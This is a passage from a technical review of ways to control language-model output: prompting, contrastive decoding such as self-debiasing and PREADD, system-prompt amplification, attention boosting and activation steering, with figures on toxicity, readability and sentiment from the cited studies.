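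*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found that base models matched people's behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap grew with each generation of Qwen. Shapira and colleagues had found the same advantage in bargaining games. But *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on detecting illicit promotion, with 32 examples each, and found that the tuned versions did better in all three families. Detection has right and wrong answers, so it resembles the ability tests in Sorensen and colleagues' study more than the survey task.

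These findings are compatible because a request and a set of examples give a model different information. "Write politely" relies on a concept of politeness that the model already has, and tuning makes the model apply it. Twenty letters by one person show a style that has no name, and the model has to depart from its default style to copy it. Tuned models should therefore do better with the request, and base models may do better with the letters. The division isn't strict, since five scored examples were enough for full control of formality in two small tuned models in *GenCtrl*. None of these studies tested the idea directly by comparing a stated attribute with an unnamed style in the same pair of models.

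### Instruction data in the training of base models

Comparisons of base and tuned models assume that the base model was not trained on instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* warns that developers increasingly include instruction data in base training, which would make its results less surprising. If a base model has already learned to answer requests, training it on poems may only bring that behaviour back. OLMo, whose developers did not add such data on purpose, gave similar results to Llama-2, so hidden instruction data is unlikely to fully explain the results.

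When a base model's training data includes instructions, comparing it with a tuned model understates the effect of instruction tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a polite request lowers toxicity by 20% in a tuned model and has no effect in a base model trained without instruction data. If the base model in the experiment was trained on some instruction data, the request might lower its toxicity by 8%. The experimenter would then attribute 12 points to training on instructions, although it accounts for all 20. A prompt such as URIAL would also look better than it should, because its examples would only have to elicit behaviour the model had already learned.

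This matters for recent families such as Qwen3 and SmolLM3, which Macocco and colleagues used to compare base and tuned models. A reader can't determine what the training data contained from the label "base" or from a quick test with a chat prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when the prompt used the chat template, and concludes that the model could not interpret the template's special tokens. But a developer can put requests and answers into the training data as ordinary text, without those tokens. A model trained on that text could fail on the template and still follow a plainly written instruction.

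Models with public training data allow a better check, because researchers can search the data for requests followed by answers. If the developers have also published versions saved during base training, researchers could give the same polite instruction to versions saved before and after the model was first trained on such data, and measure how much the response changes.

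## Making a prompt count for more, and comparing it with changes inside the network

An instruction that barely affects a text may have left the model's predictions unchanged, or it may have shifted them in the right direction by too little to matter. A form of contrastive decoding can tell these cases apart by exaggerating the shift. At each token, the software runs the model with and without the instruction, multiplies the difference between the two predictions, and uses the result to choose the next token. If the instruction asks for politeness and the text becomes more polite, the original shift was in the right direction but too small. If the text stays the same, there was no shift to exaggerate, and if it becomes ruder, the instruction shifted the predictions in the wrong direction.

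"Registered" means only that the instruction changed the predictions in the right direction. A heading that merely sounds courteous could pass the same test.

### Recognising a trait without avoiding it

One of the early methods of this kind came from a test of whether base models can recognise toxic text. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, put a text in quotation marks and followed it with a question, such as whether the text contained a threat. They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

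p(trait | text) = p(Yes) ÷ [p(Yes) + p(No)]

They tested GPT-2 and Google's T5, neither instruction-tuned, on 20,000 texts for each of six traits, and counted an answer as right if it matched Perspective's label. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 72.7% of the time on average, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 was right 87.3% of the time.

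The test was easier than real use because the texts were the 10,000 most and 10,000 least likely to have each trait. The researchers also used 2,000 labelled examples to choose how probable "Yes" had to be to count as a yes. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 30% after threats and 10% after harmless texts would always answer "No", but a cut-off of 20% would make all its verdicts correct. Base models likewise ranked suitable responses above unsuitable ones but almost never wrote a good response themselves.

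Nearly all the models did much worse when the prompt left out the words "Question:" and "Answer:". This fits the document explanation, since those words make the prompt look like a quiz, a kind of document in which "Yes" or "No" often comes next.

Schick and colleagues then used the models' ability to recognise a trait to help them avoid it, a method they call self-debiasing. The software runs the network once on the ordinary text and once with a prefix such as "The following text contains a threat". A word that becomes more probable after the prefix is suspect. For each word, the software computes

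Δ = p(word | text) − p(word | prefix, text)

If Δ is negative for a word, the method multiplies that word's ordinary probability by e^(λΔ), but never by less than 0.01, where λ sets the strength of the reduction. It leaves other words' probabilities unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the prefix raises an insult's probability from 20% to 30%, so Δ is −0.1. With λ = 10, the software multiplies the original 20% by 0.37, which leaves about 8% after rescaling. With λ = 100, it leaves about 0.25%. An insult that rises from 1% to 2% is just as suspect, since its probability has doubled, but λ = 10 cuts the original 1% by only a tenth because the rule uses the difference, not the ratio.

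The researchers tested the largest GPT-2 on 1,225 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that lead many models to write very toxic text. On average, each of the six traits appeared in 39.4% of its continuations. Self-debiasing lowered this to 28.8% with λ = 10 and 17.6% with λ = 100. Crowd workers also read continuations of 100 of the prompts. They judged 39.0% of the ordinary continuations and 19.7% of the debiased ones to be toxic, and found the debiased ones slightly more fluent. By contrast, OpenAI's request for respectful text had no visible effect on the much larger GPT-3, although the two tests used different prompts and ways of choosing tokens.

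Self-debiasing sometimes failed completely. One prompt broke off in the middle of an abusive quotation, and GPT-2 produced the same death threat with and without the method. The next words may already have been so likely that the prefix could hardly raise their probability, leaving the method almost no difference to act on.

Schick and colleagues explain why they didn't simply put "The following text is not racist" before the text. Models of the time handled negation badly. A reader would also expect such a sentence to introduce a text that someone might mistake for racist, since people don't say this about text that obviously isn't. A base model that had learned this pattern would be more likely to follow the sentence with a text about racism.

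### Whether tuned models recognise bias

In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested recognition again in three tuned models, using questions about social bias. A question might ask which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with a phone. The context gives the answer in half the cases, and in the rest the right answer is "Unknown" because the context doesn't say.

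Llama-2-7B-Chat recognised biased answers well, but it also called more than 90% of the unbiased ones biased. Asking the models to avoid bias had a similar effect on their answers. With one such request, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 36% to 90% on questions without enough information, but fell from 77% to 17% on questions that the context did answer. It chose "Unknown" for 77% of those answerable questions, up from 13%. The standard bias score did not reflect this failure because it leaves out "Unknown" answers. On the same questions, the score improved from 4.7 to 3.1, where zero is ideal.

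The drawback was smaller for GPT-3.5. A request that also told it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 79% to 98% on questions without enough information and lowered it from 89% to 71% on the others.

These results cast doubt on the idea that models understand bias, but they don't refute the older findings on toxicity. Yang and colleagues used the raw probability of "Yes", while Schick and colleagues chose a cut-off for each model, so a model that answers "Yes" too often could fail the first test and pass the second. The 2025 study also tested requests in the prompt, not the decoding method. It matters for politeness because it shows that a request can improve the score by making the model evasive.

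### Running a prompt in reverse

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, developed a similar method that works with ratios and can strengthen a prefix as well as reverse it. The probability of the next token is proportional to

p(token | prefix, text)^α × p(token | text)^(1 − α)

With α = 0 the prefix has no effect, and α = 1 is ordinary prompting. Setting α = 2 applies the prefix's effect on the odds twice, and α = −1 applies it in reverse. If a toxic prefix doubles the probability of an insult, α = −1 roughly halves the insult's original probability, whether that was 1% or 20%.

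They tested this on OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta, with 1,000 random prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and the 1,000 most toxic ones. For PREADD, the prefix said that the following text contained stereotypes, threats, sexual content or swearing, and α was −1. For comparison, they tried ordinary prompting with a negated version, which said that the text contained none of these. The table gives average Perspective scores, including FUDGE's, which reweights tokens with a trained classifier.

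| Method | Random prompts | Most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| Negated description | 0.200 | 0.441 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| PREADD, toxic description reversed | 0.134 | 0.299 |

The negated description made the base model's output more toxic, by 32% on the random prompts and 18% on the most toxic ones. On GPT-J, another base model, it raised the score on very toxic prompts from 0.301 to 0.332. This is close to a test of "Do not be rude", although the sentence describes a text rather than forbidding anything. Exaggerating the effect of this prefix would probably have increased toxicity further, so users can't assume that more emphasis will help when a negated instruction doesn't work.

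Such sentences don't always backfire. When Pei and colleagues told the models that a text contained no gender stereotypes, bias in pronoun choice rose from 0.201 to 0.254 in OPT but fell from 0.252 to 0.219 in GPT-J.

The reversed toxic description worked on the same OPT model, presumably because text introduced as offensive usually is offensive. When the prompts were very toxic, people judged 56% of the ordinary continuations toxic, compared with 44% of those produced with PREADD. Some of the improvement may come from changes of subject, which Pei and colleagues noticed in some continuations.

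In their sentiment test, a base model responded to a prompt, but too weakly. They gave OPT the first 32 tokens of positive film reviews and wanted negative continuations. It wrote these 16.8% of the time without a prefix and 30.7% after a sentence describing the text as very negative. With α = 2, the share rose to 63.1%. The sentence alone multiplied the odds of a negative continuation by about 2.2. Applying that factor twice would give only 49%, so the effect seems to have built up as each negative word made further ones more likely.

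The stronger effect also lowered the quality of the text. Perplexity rose from 51 without a prefix to 68, and the continuations became less similar in meaning to the openings. When the magnitude of α exceeded about 2.5, the text tended to become incoherent, because the method can multiply the probability of nonsensical tokens as well as suitable ones. Pei and colleagues recommend removing very improbable tokens before applying it.

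### Turning up a system prompt

Tuned models can also give an instruction too little weight, usually because it goes against how they normally write. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, apply the same idea to system prompts. They run the model once with the user's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and combine the scores that each token has before the softmax:

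score = score with prompt + α × (score with prompt − score with default)

Here α = 0 is ordinary prompting, and α = 1 corresponds to PREADD's α = 2.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one polite and one rude, and the instruction raises the probability of the polite one from 30% to 40%. Its odds rise from 3:7 to 4:6, a factor of about 1.56. Each further unit of α multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the probability is 51% at α = 1, 62% at α = 2, and about 72% at α = 3. If the instruction had no effect, the probability would stay at 30% for any α. If the instruction had lowered it from 30% to 25%, α = 3 would lower it further, to 14%.

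When the software always picks the most probable token, as it did in these experiments, a small shift in probability can change the text completely. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the polite token from 40% to 51%, so the software goes from always picking the rude token to always picking the polite one.

Exaggeration can in principle also overcome a hostile context. In the example with two kinds of document, the instruction was four times as common in compliant documents as in hostile ones, but offsetting a hostile opening line required a factor of 80. An α of about 2.2 would raise the factor from 4 to 80 if the model chose the continuation as a whole instead of token by token.

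Dong and colleagues tested five tuned models. To control readability, they used the system prompt to tell each model to write like a person aged 6, 12, 18 or 25. The table shows how far the text was from the target on average, in Flesch–Kincaid grades.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.80 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.36 | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
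| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 3.13 | 2.70 | 2.55 |

The errors fell in every model, so the models miss the target reading level partly because they give the prompt too little weight. But even at α = 2 they missed by between 1.4 and 2.6 grades. The method pushes the text further in the direction the prompt already moves it, without setting a point at which to stop. This could explain why the 32-billion-parameter Qwen did slightly worse at α = 2 than at α = 1. The averages also combine all four ages, so they may hide a large improvement for six-year-olds and little change for adults.

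The effect was larger on requests that go further against a tuned model's usual behaviour. When prompted to answer school maths problems like a weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% right, but at α = 2 it got 11% right. Its accuracy when prompted to answer like a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so part of the drop to 11% was probably a loss of ability rather than imitation of a weak student.

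On IFEval, a test of checkable requirements such as length and format, α = 1 raised the strict score in every model, and by 8.5 points in Llama. The paper gives the average gain as 5.2 points, but its detailed results average 3.1. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with ordinary prompting. Exaggeration also made the wording matter less. Across five wordings of the same requirements, Qwen-2.5-7B scored between 57% and 64% at α = 0 and between 65% and 69% at α = 1. The wording that scored lowest at α = 0 scored highest at α = 1, so its content had evidently affected the predictions even without exaggeration.

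The choice of default prompt determines what the method exaggerates. In one test, the system prompt limited the model to a field such as medicine. At α = 2, Llama refused 81% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18%, but accepted only 44% of the questions within its field, down from 99%. This drop contradicts Dong and colleagues' statement that acceptance remained stable. When they replaced the default with a prompt for an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, Llama accepted 96% of the questions in its field even at α = 3, while refusing 63% of the off-topic ones. Comparing the prompt with its specific opposite seems to have isolated the restriction better than comparing it with a general assistant, although Llama still refused only 5% of the off-topic questions that were disguised to trick it.

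The method roughly doubles the computation because the network has to process two prompts. It also needs the scores of all tokens, which many commercial services do not provide. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with an α between 0.5 and 1. They did not test toxicity or base models, so the evidence that instructions affect base models too weakly comes from the older work on GPT-2 and OPT.

### Attention and borrowed vectors

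Two other methods work inside the network but start from an ordinary instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues multiply the attention weights on the instruction's tokens by a constant, then rescale all the weights so they add up to 1. If the instruction received 10% of the attention at some point in the network, a constant of 5 would raise its share to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. They report better overall control than with plain prompting or with adding vectors to the activations.

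Attention boosting strengthens an instruction inside the network, whereas contrastive decoding strengthens its effect on the final prediction. Boosting could therefore help even when the instruction has no visible effect on the output, if more attention would produce one. It seems risky for prohibitions, because boosting "Do not use the word Paris" would also increase attention to "Paris".

"Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering" (ICLR 2025) turns an instruction into a vector. The researchers ran a model on the same requests with and without the instruction and took the difference in its activations. Adding this difference to the activations in later runs made the model follow the instruction more often, even when the prompt omitted it. They tested requirements on format, length and the words to include. Vectors taken from tuned models also improved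 the corresponding base models.

To follow an instruction, a network has to turn the wording into an internal signal and then turn that signal into suitable text. If a signal from the tuned model works in the base model, the base model must already be able to do at least some of the second step. Much of the gap between the two models would then lie in the first step, which also fits the finding that a few hundred narrow examples are enough to make a base model answer general requests.

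The result doesn't prove this, though. A vector for a format might simply make the tokens of that format more probable, without doing what an instruction normally does. One fixed vector could also more plausibly represent "answer in capital letters" than a request for politeness, which calls for different words in every sentence. A useful test would be to take a vector for politeness from a tuned model, add it to the base model, and check whether the complaint about the waiter becomes polite but remains a complaint.

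### Prompting and activation steering on the same task

If a model gives an instruction too little weight, changing its activations directly might work better than prompting. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) compared the two methods on summaries. For each steering vector, the researchers took 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one attribute and subtracted the average activations for one side from the average for the other. During generation, they multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations in the middle and later layers. The prompts asked for the attribute, its opposite, or neither.

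The table gives average scores for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on news articles. A lower reading-difficulty score means simpler text, and the encouraging prompt was an instruction to use simple language.

| Attribute | Opposite requested | Neutral prompt | Attribute requested | Steering at 1 | Steering at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
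| Sentiment | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Topic | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Asking for simple language had about the same effect as moderate steering. Asking for complex language raised the difficulty score by 1.2 points, while steering in that direction raised it by at most 0.7. Doubling the strength of the steering towards simple text worsened the average and doubled the spread between summaries. But stronger steering affected sentiment and topic much more than prompting did.

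The toxicity test measured whether a prompt could add toxicity, since the neutral summaries contained none to remove. Prompting added hardly any. Moderate steering similarly failed in larger models, which Braun and colleagues attribute to safety training. Only strong steering raised toxicity, and it also degraded the text. The test did not measure how well a prompt would reduce toxicity in a model that produces a lot of it.

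They tested thirteen models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Both methods worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more, and the two were about equally effective in those models. Prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. Steering at strengths above 2 made models repeat words, and at lower strengths it could still make them invent facts. For example, a summary steered towards optimism might include good news that wasn't in the article. Steering for readability caused less of this, probably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing what happened.

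Combining a prompt with steering gave the strongest control. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a prompt plus steering at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone at 1.5, and the lower strength degrades the text less. The combination's advantage shrank at higher strengths. In the three-billion-parameter Llama, only the combination produced strongly toxic text at moderate strengths. The request for toxicity may therefore have reached the network, with safety training keeping toxicity out of the text until steering weakened the effect of that training.

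### Why the comparisons disagree

Xu and colleagues found prompting clearly better than steering overall, but the size of its lead depended largely on what they asked for. They tested broad aims such as more enthusiasm, ways of achieving those aims such as celebratory emphasis, and specific words such as "hooray". The table shows their combined scores for Gemma-2-9B, out of 4, averaged over language, personality and sentiment. RePS trains its steering vector on pairs of good and bad answers, while DiffMean computes its vector by subtracting average activations, much as Braun and colleagues did.

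| Target | Plain instruction | RePS | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aim | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| Way of achieving it | 3.21 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Specific word | 3.12 | 1.92 | 0.09 |

For broad aims, the three methods were about equal. Prompting led overall mainly because a prompt can name a specific word, such as "hooray", while a vector built from average activations doesn't pick out a single word well. RePS also matched a plain instruction on broad aims in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding three worked examples to the prompt put prompting clearly ahead in those two models but hardly changed the result in Gemma.

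The comparison also depends on how answers are scored. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, which penalizes low ratings heavily. An answer rated 4, 2 and 2 gets 2.4, while one rated 3 on everything gets 3. On Gemma's broad aims, RePS scored 3.10 for expressing the concept, well above the plain instruction's 2.66, so steering would have won if only the concept had been measured. But its answers were less relevant or less fluent, which removed most of that lead from the combined score.

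Fixed vectors also push equally hard at every token, even when the text already has the wanted attribute. Better steering methods can partly avoid this. LiSeCo, introduced in 2024 in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, changes the activations only as much as needed to bring a simple classifier's prediction into the permitted range. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* trains small functions, called gates, that set the steering strength from the current activations. Its nine models were all tuned, a kind that Macocco and colleagues had found resistant to steering. On single attributes, the gates did better than prompting in seven of the nine.

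The difference was larger when the models had to write in a given language and show a given behaviour, such as formality or humour, at the same time. Prompting scored 72.4 out of 100, fixed-strength vectors 49.6, and gates trained together 82.5. However, the gates had learned from examples of the wanted output, while the prompt had no examples. The gates also lowered the models' general knowledge. On four standard tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with the gates and 41.6% with the combined fixed vectors.

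Prompting looks weaker when compared with systems built for a single kind of control. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) ran ten such systems and two tuned models, Llama-2-70B and Falcon-40B, on the same openings with the same scorers. Most of the specialised systems are built on GPT-2, so they are far smaller than the tuned models. The table compares a plain request to Llama with the best specialised system for each task.

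| Task | Llama-2-70B, plain request | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| One of four topics | 55.6% | 84.3% |
| All four given words | 27.6% | 100% |

Llama's result on topics seems to conflict with Macocco and colleagues' finding that prompts are good at adding topics. The difference probably comes partly from the scorers, which had learned the categories of world news, sport, business and technology from news articles. They might not count a story about a shopkeeper as business, and specialised systems that learned from similar data would have an advantage. Macocco and colleagues' judge only had to recognise whether a text was about carrots or golf.

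The result for words has a simpler explanation. The best system, a modified version of the language model BART, inserts and replaces words until the required words are there. Llama used at least one of the four required words 90% of the time, but rarely fit all of them into its continuation. Xu and colleagues asked for only one word or phrase at a time, and prompting did well.

Adding two examples to the prompt made Llama worse on all three tasks and lowered its sentiment score from 90.7% to 82.1%. Lorandi and Belz also found that most of the specialised systems did worse than their own papers had reported. DExperts scored 50.4% on sentiment, about what guessing would give, so its control seems to have had no effect in this test. The fault could be in the method or in how it was run here. Either way, published scores for these systems may not be a reliable standard for judging a prompt.
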